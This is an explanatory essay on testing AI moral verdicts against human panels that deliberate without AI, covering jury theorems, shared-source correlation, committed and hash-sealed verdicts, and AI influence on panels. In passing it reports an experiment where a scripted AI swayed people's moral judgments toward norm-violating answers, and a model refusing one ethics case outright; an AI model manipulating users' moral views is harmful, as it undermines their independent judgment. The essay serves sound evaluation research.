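# Checking AI moral verdicts against human panels that deliberate without AI

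## The problem and the proposed test

A moral verdict answers a question about what someone ought to do or what an institution ought to allow. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give such verdicts on request. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write that models already handle moral questions in healthcare chatbots that advise on treatment and in systems that moderate online content. Researchers have no settled way to tell whether these verdicts are good.

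One proposal for checking an AI's moral verdicts is to compare them with the conclusions that a group of people reach on the same questions after long discussion without help from AI. The group might be a citizens' assembly, a deliberative poll or a panel of experts. If the AI and the group reach the same answer without contact, their agreement may count as evidence in the AI's favour. How much it counts depends on several conditions, including whether the two really were separate and whether the AI had seen the case or its accepted answer in training.

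### Why no answer key exists

Most tests of AI systems compare the system's answers with an answer key and report the share that match. This suits arithmetic and much of medicine. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, give the example of two dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous. A biopsy can settle that question, and their profession's standards of care might settle a disagreement about treatment. Two ethicists who disagree about whether a hospital may pay for a kidney have no comparable test. They may also disagree about which principles apply, and even about what morality is, so appealing to professional consensus does little to settle the question either.

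Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 (75%) scored the models against a reference standard. Some papers took the standard from paid online workers, others from experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that, outside extreme cases, nobody can supply a ground truth (a known right answer) for a moral question, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Anyone who wants a standard must then reduce many conflicting answers to one. Different ways of doing this produce different standards, and there is no neutral way to choose between them.

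*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) raises the more radical objection that any benchmark for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them, which philosophers dispute. Even someone who is confident that moral facts exist may not know what they are in hard cases, which are where people want advice. A test made up only of easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for amusement, would have an uncontroversial answer key, but examiners would learn almost nothing from it.

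Another option is to score models without an answer key. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, scores whether their answers are reasonable, meaning that the verdict falls within a socially acceptable range and rests on good reasoning. But someone has to decide where that range ends and which reasoning is good. A second AI could do this cheaply, but *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likens that to having students mark each other's homework. People therefore still need to do the marking.

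### Asking people who have already read the answer

Lazar invites doubters to put a personal dilemma or a public policy question to one of the best models and read the answer. He expects it to be more sensible than what most humans would offer, and he may well be right. But reading the answer and then judging it has a weakness as a test.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a careful study of this general kind. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 write advice on each. Among people who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% said they would rather have advice from a human expert than from an AI. In a separate group that read both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's. With the labels removed, the share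 was 46.3%. Readers may have recognized good advice, or they may have been swayed by fluent prose. The study was about trust, so it measured which advice people preferred and not what they would have concluded about the dilemmas on their own.

There is a serious possibility that people agree with an AI's moral verdict because it persuaded them, whether or not the verdict is good. In an experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a supposed AI that read out scripted reasons moved people's moral judgments about as far as a unanimous human majority did, and it moved them towards answers chosen to go against accepted norms. Agreement is evidence for a verdict only to the extent that people would not have agreed with a bad one. Lazar himself is wary of asking raters which answer they prefer, because a response's length and style often sway them.

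Researchers could ask readers to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This prevents the AI from swaying their answer, but it compares the AI's verdict with a judgment that each person made alone in a few minutes. In the proposed test, people also answer before they see the AI's verdict, but they first deliberate in panels without AI.

### The five steps

The test runs as follows.

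1. Choose the cases.
2. Record the AI's verdicts.
3. Convene a panel that has no AI input.
4. Record the panel's conclusion.
5. Compare the two by a rule fixed beforehand.

An invented case, with invented numbers, will show what each step involves. Surgeons have a new procedure that moves a patient's post-surgical pain to a consenting volunteer, who feels it at half strength. Should a public hospital pay volunteers?

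**Choosing the cases.** The pain-transfer case suits the test because it raises conflicting moral considerations. Every transfer halves the total pain, and the volunteer agrees to it. Payment would attract more volunteers, but those who came for the money would mostly be poor, so the hospital would in effect be moving pain from patients to the poor. The write-up should settle the medical facts (say, that the pain lasts three days, does no lasting harm, and stops if the volunteer withdraws), so that any remaining disagreement is moral. It should not list the moral considerations. Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly all existing tests give the model a scenario with the relevant features already picked out, and they reckon that picking them out is 99% of the work.

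One case is also too few. If each answer is yes or no, a coin flip has a 50% chance of matching the panel on one case, but only about a 2% chance of matching it on 15 or more cases out of 20.

**Recording the verdicts.** A committed verdict is the AI's answer together with the model version and the prompt, recorded before the panel meets and not changed afterwards. An AI's answer can change with the wording or format of the question, which complicates getting a verdict to record. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the same question. UAB Reporter (2026), in an account of a *Nature* paper on testing moral competence, describes models that gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open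 reply.

The organisers therefore need to ask several times, in several wordings, and decide in advance what to do if the answers differ. Lazar asks whether a model's true answer is any single reply or the one that many replies settle on. For the pain-transfer case, suppose the organisers ask 20 times and treat the most common answer as the verdict. In 17 replies, the AI opposes a fee and would have the hospital cover volunteers' expenses and lost wages. The organisers date that answer and file it with the three dissenting replies.

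An unaided panel deliberates with no AI input to its materials, discussion or votes. Its members might hear from a surgeon, someone who has carried another patient's pain, an economist who studies paid plasma donation and a campaigner against poverty. No chatbot summarises the briefing papers or moderates the small groups, and nobody tells the members what the AI answered. Keeping AI out takes some discipline, because enthusiasts for citizens' assemblies have proposed using it for most of these jobs. For a fair comparison, the AI should have had the same briefing as the panel when it gave its verdict.

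The organisers have to specify whether the panel's conclusion is a vote, a recommendation, or the spread of members' private answers after discussion, and exactly what the members vote on. For example, suppose a panel has three members, who all accept that the hospital should pay only if the harm to volunteers is small enough and poor volunteers would remain free to refuse. Ann thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the harm is small enough but the money would leave poor volunteers with no real choice. Carla thinks poor volunteers could refuse but finds the harm too great.

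| | Harm small enough? | Free to refuse? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel supports payment if its members vote on the conditions, but opposes it if they vote on payment directly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this kind of result well known, and it can arise in a panel of any size.

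Convergence is agreement between the AI's committed verdict and the panel's conclusion, reached without contact between the two. Suppose the AI's verdict is to cover volunteers' expenses but pay no fee. At the end, 100 panel members give private answers: 46 would cover expenses only, 38 would pay a capped fee and 16 would pay whatever fee attracts enough volunteers. The AI's verdict matches the most popular option, but 54 members want some kind of fee. From the same count, an admirer of the AI could honestly report agreement and a critic could honestly report disagreement. Writing down a rule before the panel meets removes that choice. If the rule is that the AI must side with the majority on whether to pay any fee at all, then the AI and the panel disagree.

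### Three kinds of panel

A citizens' assembly is a group of usually about 100 to 150 people chosen by lot, with the draw adjusted so that members resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Over several weekends, they hear from experts, interested parties and campaigners, then deliberate in groups with trained facilitators, and finally vote on recommendations. An assembly could give a more detailed answer than yes or no on the pain-transfer case, such as allowing capped payment with a yearly limit on transfers per volunteer. But an assembly normally spends all its weekends on one topic, so a test that relied on assemblies would have few cases.

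The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a process in which a random, representative sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, receives vetted and balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, puts questions to competing experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. The meeting traditionally lasts a weekend. Four American polls that the paper drew on had between 393 and 962 participants. The poll produces a distribution of individual answers before and after deliberation, with no joint recommendation. Including the first survey in the test lets researchers check whether the AI's verdict is closer to what people thought before the discussion or after it.

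An expert panel consists of people chosen for training or experience in ethics or in the field concerned. It has no standard size or duration. Members may judge cases separately, in an hour or two at a screen, or meet and work towards a consensus, as a hospital ethics committee does. For a preliminary study, Meincke and colleagues recruited 18 experts, including 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and asked them to assess the advice individually. Either each member or the panel as a whole gives a verdict on each case. Because the work goes faster, an expert panel can get through dozens of cases.

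### Studies that do part of the test

As of December 2026, searches of the preprint and biomedical literature had found no study that combines all five steps. The searches did not cover news reports or the wider web, so they could have missed an exercise described only there. The evidence comes from studies that each carry out some of the steps.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* covers the choice of cases and the recording of verdicts. The researchers wrote 60 original dilemmas in medical ethics and put each one to five models three times, using a fixed prompt that required a yes-or-no answer. They compared the models only with one another, so the results show how much the models agree but not how their verdicts would compare with a human panel's.

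*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared a panel of physicians with three language models on 44 cases about patient autonomy. It measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The physicians agreed well with each other (0.77), but the original models agreed poorly with the physicians' consensus, scoring 0 (Gemini), 0.14 (LLaMA) and 0.32 (ChatGPT). The researchers then adjusted the models to fit the consensus, and the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Only the earlier scores reflect anything like a committed verdict, because a model adjusted to fit the panel's answers has not reached them independently.

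Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models, mostly about policy proposals that citizens had discussed in earlier deliberative polls. The conversations tended to shift opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The study measured the models' influence on people, which the five-step test is designed to exclude, and it did not involve any AI verdicts.

A simulated panel, in which AI agents are given human profiles and made to discuss the question, would be far cheaper than a panel of people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an attempt to simulate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. The researchers built agents from the profiles of actual respondents, but the agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. In separate experiments, the agents changed their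 positions about as much when they could not see one another's contributions, so discussion was not the main cause of the changes.

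## What agreement between an AI and a separate panel can show

If an AI and an unaided panel both oppose paying volunteers in the pain-transfer case, someone who already trusted the panel has a reason to trust the AI a little more. Courts reason similarly about witnesses. When two witnesses who have never spoken to each other tell the same story, the simplest explanation is that both saw it happen. That explanation is weaker if they talked beforehand or read about the incident in the same newspaper.

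### The four premises

Applied to an AI's committed verdict, the argument runs as follows.

1. Neither side influenced the other.
2. The AI did not simply recall the human answer.
3. The panel's deliberation tends to improve moral judgment.
4. Agreement would be unlikely unless the AI's judgment were also good.

Conclusion: agreement raises confidence in the AI's moral judgment.

Each premise faces a serious objection.

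Keeping AI out of a panel's deliberations does not undo its earlier influence on the members. Some will have asked chatbots for advice for years, and people can defer to chatbots on moral questions. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, one participant answered yes when asked whether the AI knew more about moral questions than they did.

An AI that had memorised the answer could give the same reply as one that had worked it out, so recall is hard to rule out from the replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The clearest example is contamination, where the test case or its answer was in that data.

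Discussion can make people worse judges, for instance when they conform to the majority or drift towards an extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) conjectures that deliberation usually improves judgment, but lists ways it can fail, such as misleading evidence spreading through the group.

Finally, an AI with poor moral judgment might agree with the panel because both had absorbed the same views from the same culture. This objection is the hardest to overcome, because it applies even if organisers keep the AI and the panel apart, write new cases and run the discussion very well.

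### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical case for trusting a group over a single person goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

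If 11 voters are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. This figure is the sum of the probabilities that 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or all 11 of them are right. With three voters it is 65%, and with 101 voters it is about 98%, because the share of correct votes tends to be closer to 60%, and so above half, when there are more voters. If each of the 11 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

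A citizens' assembly does not meet the theorem's independence condition. If it did, 100 or so moderately reliable people could settle moral questions almost without error. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and that every juror sees the hair and finds it convincing. An observer who knows that the defendant is innocent, and learns that ten jurors have voted to convict, will conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to convict too. Under Condorcet's condition, the ten votes would not change the observer's expectation about the eleventh.

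Dietrich and List prove that when all jurors judge from the same evidence, a larger jury interprets that evidence better but cannot make up for defects in it. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. An unaided panel closely resembles this jury because its members read the same briefing and hear the same speakers.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, reach a similar limit by dividing problems into easy ones, where each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and hard ones, where the circumstances mislead and each person is more likely to be wrong. In their model, as a group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the proportion of easy problems. As an invented example, suppose 80% of moral questions are easy and 20% are hard, and each panel member is right 60% of the time on the easy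 ones and 40% on the hard ones. The majority of an 11-member panel is then right on 65% of all questions. Adding members raises that figure, but never above 80%, because the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the hard questions.

Before the pain-transfer panel deliberates, perhaps only one member knows what it is like to need money badly enough to sell blood plasma. Afterwards they all know something about it, which probably makes each of them a better judge. But they also share a new possible source of error, because if that member's testimony was unrepresentative, it misleads all of them. A panel may still be well worth having, but 100 members who have deliberated together provide much less independent evidence than 100 separate witnesses. When comparing their verdict with an AI's, it is safer to count the panel as a single judge whose reliability is uncertain.

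### Separate judges with a common source

Once the panel counts as one judge, the AI is a second, and independence matters again. Preventing all contact between them ensures that neither influences the other, but it does not make their answers statistically independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who think better of defendants on sunny days. Even if the jurors never speak to one another, their verdicts are correlated because the same weather affects them all.

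A common cause here is anything that shaped both answers. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing. Panel members grew up reading some of it, and the experts who brief them may have written some of it. Suppose that most ethicists who have written about selling kidneys oppose it, and that their arguments appear throughout the AI's training data. A bioethicist uses the same arguments in the panel's briefing on pain transfer, and both the AI and the panel reject the fee. If those ethicists have overestimated how far money corrupts consent, the AI and the panel agree but are both wrong for the same reason.

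In an invented example, an AI and a panel each answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and each is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If they judge independently, both are right on 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68 questions and are right on 94% of those. Someone 80% confident in one of the AI's verdicts can therefore raise that confidence to 94% on learning that the panel agrees.

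Now suppose that a single shared source determines both answers on 50 of the 100 questions, and that this source is also right 80% of the time. The AI and the panel always agree on those 50 questions, and they are right on 40 and wrong on 10. On the other 50 they judge independently as before, so both are right on 32 and both are wrong on 2. In total, they agree on 84 questions and are right on 72 of them, or 86%.

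| Out of 100 questions | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared source | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Shared source settles half | 72 | 12 | 16 | 86% |
| Shared source settles all | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

As agreement rises from 68% to 84% to 100%, it becomes weaker evidence that the AI is right. In the bottom row, the AI and the panel always agree, so learning that they agree leaves the probability that the AI is right at 80%, the same as before. A developer who reported only the agreement rate would make this test look the most impressive, even though it is the least informative.

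The AI is equally good in all three rows. Sharing a source with the panel does not make its verdicts worse, and if the source is reliable, the verdicts will be too. But a shared source does reduce how much we learn from comparing the AI's verdicts with the panel's. The common-cause objection therefore shows that this method could fail to detect bad moral judgment in an AI, not that the AI's judgment is bad.

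Statisticians usually deal with common causes by holding them fixed. If two things do not affect each other, they are independent once everything that influenced both is accounted for. In principle, then, the organisers could list every influence the AI and the panel share and check whether the two agree more often than those influences would predict. Nobody can make such a list for a language model and 100 citizens, but organisers can look for cases where the obvious common causes would have produced a different answer from the one the AI and the panel both gave.

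### Good judgment or common opinion

One hypothesis is that the AI judges well, meaning that it notices the considerations that matter and weighs them sensibly, even in cases where most people would at first get the answer wrong. Another is that it repeats common opinion by giving whatever answer is most common in the writing it learned from. Real systems may do some of each, but the two hypotheses are worth separating because they predict the same verdict on most questions.

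There is some evidence that an AI may agree with a panel because it follows majority opinion rather than because it judges well. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared people's judgments of detailed real-life dilemmas with those of language models. The models matched people well where people largely agreed, but did much worse at reflecting the range of views where people were divided. The paper describes a systematic tendency to approximate majority opinion. However, a good judge would also side with the majority on easy questions, so the finding does not settle which explanation is correct.

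An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a result should shift their belief between the two hypotheses. They multiply their prior odds that the AI judges well by the probability of the result if the AI judges well, divided by its probability if the AI repeats common opinion. The observer below starts at even odds, and all the probabilities are invented.

Agreement on a typical question can be weak evidence that an AI judges well. Suppose an observer thinks the AI is equally likely to judge well or to repeat common opinion, and that the chance of the panel agreeing with it is 0.80 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. If they agree, the probability that the AI judges well rises from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75), or about 52%, even though the panel may have spent several weekends deliberating.

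Suppose the panel's first survey shows a clear majority against the AI's verdict. If the AI judges well, the panel has a 0.50 chance of adopting the verdict by the end, because the reasons for it have a fair chance of emerging in the discussion. If the AI repeats common opinion, the chance is only 0.15, because the panel has no particular reason to move that way. If the panel does adopt the verdict, the probability that the AI judges well rises from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15), or about 77%.

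Agreement was less likely in this second case on either hypothesis, but it is stronger evidence because the ratio between the two probabilities is more than three to one, instead of barely above one to one. An observer would need about 19 ordinary agreements in a row, on unrelated questions, to shift their confidence as much. Disagreement would also have counted more against the AI in the harder case. If the panel had kept its original view, the observer's confidence would have fallen from 50% to 37%, whereas an ordinary disagreement would have lowered it only to 44%.

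How strongly a panel's change of mind supports the AI's verdict depends on why the panel moved. Opinions that are common in an AI's training data may not be common among the panel's members, since people who write a great deal differ from people who do not. If the briefing came from the same educated circles as the training data, members might simply move from their neighbours' views to those of the people who write briefings. An AI that merely repeated the latter views would then seem to have foreseen the result of careful thought. If the observer raises the 0.15 to 0.40 to allow for this, the same change of mind takes them from 50% to only about 56%. So a change of mind is good evidence to the extent that the briefing was fair to both sides and drew on material the AI's developers had not effectively used already.

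Each side's reasons might help to distinguish the hypotheses. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked human annotators and several language models to judge 500 short moral items and give reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's judgment on 88% to 89% of items, but their reasons matched less well. In one item, someone at a toll booth says they need not pay cash because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all items of this type, the annotators' most frequent reason was that an excuse was irrelevant (38%), while the three commercial models' was that something was morally wrong (57%).

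*Agreement Is Not Alignment* treats this as a warning that agreement can be falsely reassuring. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) explains that a model that is right for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations. If a model's verdict on the toll-booth item depends on the theft, while people's verdict depends on the bad excuse, the two would disagree in a case where someone offers a bad excuse that involves no crime.

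But differences in stated reasons are weaker evidence than they look, because people also gave different reasons from one another. When annotators chose from a list of ten moral principles in the everyday cases, the overlap between two people's choices averaged 0.42, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between a person and a model was not much lower, at 0.35. Only five annotators took part, three per item, and they came from broadly similar Central European backgrounds. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons a model states may have little to do with what produced its answer.

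They also found that the three commercial models overlapped with one another at 0.69, far more than people did with people. This bears on the common-cause objection, because if several AIs from different companies all agree with a panel, their agreement seems closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

### What "right" means

To say that an AI is "right 80% of the time" on moral questions is to assume that something makes a moral verdict right. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and their disagreement affects what anyone can conclude when an AI and a panel agree.

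For a moral realist, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If paying pain-transfer volunteers is wrong, it would still be wrong if every panel approved. The calculations above apply unchanged to this view, and the realist may conclude from convergence that the AI's verdict is more likely to be true. How much more likely depends on how reliable the panel is, which the realist has no independent way to measure. A realist may even think that a panel is likely to be wrong on some topics, as a panel of free citizens might have been about slavery in a society that depended on it. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the panel only 40%, and they judge independently, their agreement should lower confidence in the AI's verdict from 80% to 73%.

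Realists also disagree about whether moral facts cause anything. If they do not, it may seem mysterious that an AI and a panel could both respond to them. An example from Dietrich and Spiekermann suggests an explanation. Jurors in a murder trial learn that the defendant had bought cyanide. The purchase affects the jurors' opinions, and it also made the murder more likely, so their opinions are evidence of guilt even though guilt did not cause them. A realist can give a similar account of pain transfer. The volunteers' poverty is part of what makes the fee wrong, if it is wrong, and it also leads a perceptive judge to object.

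Constructivists think moral truths depend in some way on what people would accept under suitable conditions. John Rawls argued that principles of justice are those that free and equal people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free and rational discussion. No actual meeting satisfies either description. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues place real discussions on a scale topped by Habermas's unattainable ideal, in which people make and answer every argument and nobody is under any pressure.

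On this view a panel is a rough approximation of the procedure that determines what is right. It can get the answer wrong by falling short of the ideal, so convergence is still evidence and still open to the common-cause objection. The constructivist may conclude that the AI's verdict would be more likely to survive ideal discussion. Jury theorems allow this conclusion because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not require moral realism, provided that what makes an answer correct does not depend on the particular group or how it deliberates and votes.

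Dietrich and Spiekermann explicitly exclude from their model the cruder constructivist view that whatever this panel decides is right because the panel decided it. On that view, the panel would be infallible by definition, and the AI's accuracy would be the rate at which it agreed with the panel. Agreement would then prove that the AI's verdict was right in the case at hand, but an AI that was good at predicting panels would score as well as one that was good at ethics. If a second panel reached the opposite conclusion, it would be infallible too.

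The political philosopher David Estlund holds that whether a decision is correct does not depend on the vote, but he separates being correct from having authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that democratic decisions can bind people even when they are mistaken, because they come from a procedure that is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and does better than chance. He denies that greater wisdom by itself entitles anyone to rule. Someone who accepts this can treat an AI's agreement with a panel as evidence that the AI judges well and still deny that it should decide anything. A hospital that set its payment policy by asking a well-tested AI would owe its volunteers some further justification.

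One can also set moral truth aside and treat the panel only as a record of considered public judgment, meaning what the public would think if it had the time and information to think properly. James Fishkin's deliberative polls suit this reading. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which Fishkin co-wrote, defines a person's "full-consideration" attitude to a policy as the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. This is the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests. Nobody can observe it directly, but a good discussion should bring people closer to it.

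Someone who reads the panel in this way may conclude that the AI is good at predicting what the public would think on reflection. For some purposes that is enough. A health ministry might want to be sure that patients would endorse its chatbot's advice about paying volunteers if they looked into the matter. The ministry would not much mind if the chatbot and the public got their opinions from the same source, so the common-cause objection is much weaker here. It would still have to worry that the two might disagree on new questions that the shared source did not cover. Contact between the panel and an AI remains a serious problem on this reading, because a panel that has taken its views from an AI no longer shows what people think without one.

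The panel must also represent the public whose judgment it is supposed to record. *What Would Dahl Say?*, by O'Flynn and Sood, found that across 14 deliberative polls, an average of roughly three quarters of the people invited did not take part. Those who did typically knew more about politics than those who didn't. If better-informed people also more closely resemble the people who wrote an AI's training data, the panel could agree with the AI more often than the whole public would.

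Even if an AI's verdicts perfectly matched considered public judgment, that would not show that they are morally good. *Position* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model reflects the values people hold and whether it can identify and correctly apply moral principles, and notes that most research has dealt with people's values. A model can do the first without the second, because people's attitudes after full consideration still take account of their interests, and people can have an interest in injustice. Suppose that everyone on the panel might one day need surgery and that the volunteers would all come from a poorer country across the border. After a weekend of careful and well-informed discussion, the members might favour paying the volunteers very little. An AI that predicted this would be right about the members' views, even if the low pay were unjust.

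## Keeping the AI's verdict and the panel's deliberation apart

An AI and a panel can influence each other. If the organisers pick or adjust the AI's answer after hearing what the panel decided, agreement between the two is worthless as evidence. It is worth little more if the panel's members took their views from a chatbot. Organisers can prevent the first problem with a day's careful work, but keeping AI away from 100 people is much harder.

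### A verdict, not a prediction

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a public hospital should pay pain-transfer volunteers. The AI gives a verdict if it answers "No, it would be wrong to pay them", and a prediction if it answers "A citizens' assembly would probably vote against paying them." Its verdict can differ from its prediction, just as a vegetarian can think it wrong to serve beef at a town banquet and still expect the council to serve it.

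The test concerns only verdicts. An AI that predicts panels' verdicts well knows a lot about people, but so does a good pollster, and people don't treat a pollster's forecast of a death penalty vote as moral advice.

Small changes of wording can turn a request for a verdict into a request for a prediction. "What would thoughtful citizens conclude?" sounds like a more modest version of "What should the hospital do?", but to answer it the AI has to predict other people's verdict. The prompt should not mention the panel, since an AI that knows about the panel may answer with its guess about what the panel will say. The organisers also should not tune the prompt until the AI's answers match those of earlier panels.

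Even with a well-worded prompt, the AI might reach its "verdict" by working out what most people would say. To check for this, the organisers can also ask it, in a separate conversation, to predict what most people would say, and file both answers. In an invented example, the AI's verdict and prediction differ on 6 of 20 cases, and the panel sides with the verdict on 5 of those 6. Common opinion is then a poor explanation for those 5 matches, because the AI predicted that most people would answer differently. This is not proof, since the AI may just be bad at forecasting, but those 6 cases are more informative than the other 14.

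### What to put on record

A committed verdict needs a complete record of how it was obtained. If the record omits how many times the organisers asked the AI, for example, they can keep asking until they get an answer they like. The entries below are invented examples for the pain-transfer case.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's full version name, the settings and the date |
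| Prompt | The complete text, with the panel's briefing attached |
| Number of runs | 20, each in a new conversation |
| Rule for combining runs | The most common answer is the verdict; a tie means no verdict |
| Stated confidence | The AI's own figure from 0 to 1, for each run |
| Refusals | Count as no verdict, and appear in the results |

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama and colleagues, October 2026) used a similar procedure. Five models answered 60 short dilemmas three times each. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero and took the majority answer of the three runs.

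DeepSeek-R1 was the least consistent model, giving the same answer in all three runs in 51 of the 60 cases (85%). In the other nine, the verdict from a single run would have depended partly on chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B were the most consistent, at 100%. But all the runs used the same wording, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model would give the same answer to a reworded question.

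Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer one case in all three runs, and Mitsuyama and colleagues did not record an answer for it. If they had counted the refusals as "no", the AI would have appeared to agree with any panel that opposed the action. Dropping refused cases without saying so is also misleading, because an AI that refused all the hard cases would be scored only on the easy ones.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest median confidence of the five, 0.95, but changed its answer between runs in 6 of the 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.75, and never changed its answer. Stated confidence is still worth recording so that researchers can later check whether an AI matches the panel more often when it is more confident, but they should not treat 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right.

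### Sealing the record

If the organisers published the verdict in advance, everyone could check that it had not changed, but the panel's members could read it. A cryptographic hash lets the organisers commit to the verdict publicly while keeping it secret.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a file's contents from its hash alone, or to make a second file with the same hash.

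The procedure has five steps.

1. The organisers put the whole record in one file and add a long random number.
2. They calculate the file's hash.
3. Before the panel meets, they publish the hash somewhere that shows the date and that they cannot edit, such as a public registry of study plans.
4. The panel deliberates and reaches its conclusion.
5. The organisers release the file, and anyone who likes can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

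If the two hashes match, the file is the same one that existed before the panel met. If someone had changed "no fee" to "a capped fee" in the meantime, the hashes would differ. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a panel member who knew the rest of the file could hash it with each possible verdict filled in and see which hash matched.

A hash does not prove that the AI wrote the answer, or that the organisers sealed only one answer. They could seal two files with opposite verdicts, publish the hashes in different places, and later open whichever file agreed with the panel. They could also try ten prompts and seal the answer they liked best. An independent body, such as a university, could prevent both by running the prompts itself and publishing a single hash.

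Mitsuyama and colleagues report that they settled on their prompt before testing the models and did not change it in response to the answers. This is probably true, but readers can't verify it because they did not register the study or write a formal protocol.

### Choosing the model before the panel meets

The organisers must also choose the model in advance, because models in the same study sometimes disagreed. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer in 79% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.55, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

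All five models answered 59 of the cases and were unanimous in 32. In each of the other 27, at least one model said yes and at least one said no, so someone who chose a model after seeing the panel's decision could have found one that agreed with it, whichever way the panel decided.

Choosing the model that performs best over a whole set of cases is a subtler version of the same trick. If verdicts were decided by coin flips, using five coins instead of one would raise the chance that at least one matches a panel on 15 or more of 20 cases from about 2% to about 10%. Models' verdicts are more alike than separate coin flips, so the effect would be smaller, but a developer who tested five models and reported only the best would still overstate how well that model agrees with the panel.

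Much of the disagreement came from one small model, Llama-3-8B. It answered yes only 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the others, and in 13 cases the other four all gave the opposite answer. But when those four are compared only with each other, their answers still differed in 14 of the 59 cases, so restricting the test to large models would reduce the problem without solving it. The organisers can test as many models as they like, as long as they name them all beforehand and report every result.

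### Three routes by which AI reaches a panel

AI can influence a panel in three ways. Members may consult it during the panel. The organisers may use it to write briefings, run the discussion or summarise what people said. Members may also arrive with views already shaped by years of using AI.

The best evidence about panel members consulting AI comes from online research, where people do small tasks for pay. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and looked for signs of AI-assisted answers. These signs appeared in under 10% of responses from the recruitment site Prolific and over 80% from Mechanical Turk, another recruitment site. Asking people not to use AI only partly helps. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of participants used it after being asked not to.

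Researchers may not notice when this happens. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed any AI-generated ones. Some of the others may have prevented or missed them. Those who noticed them relied mostly on writing style, which is a matter of judgment.

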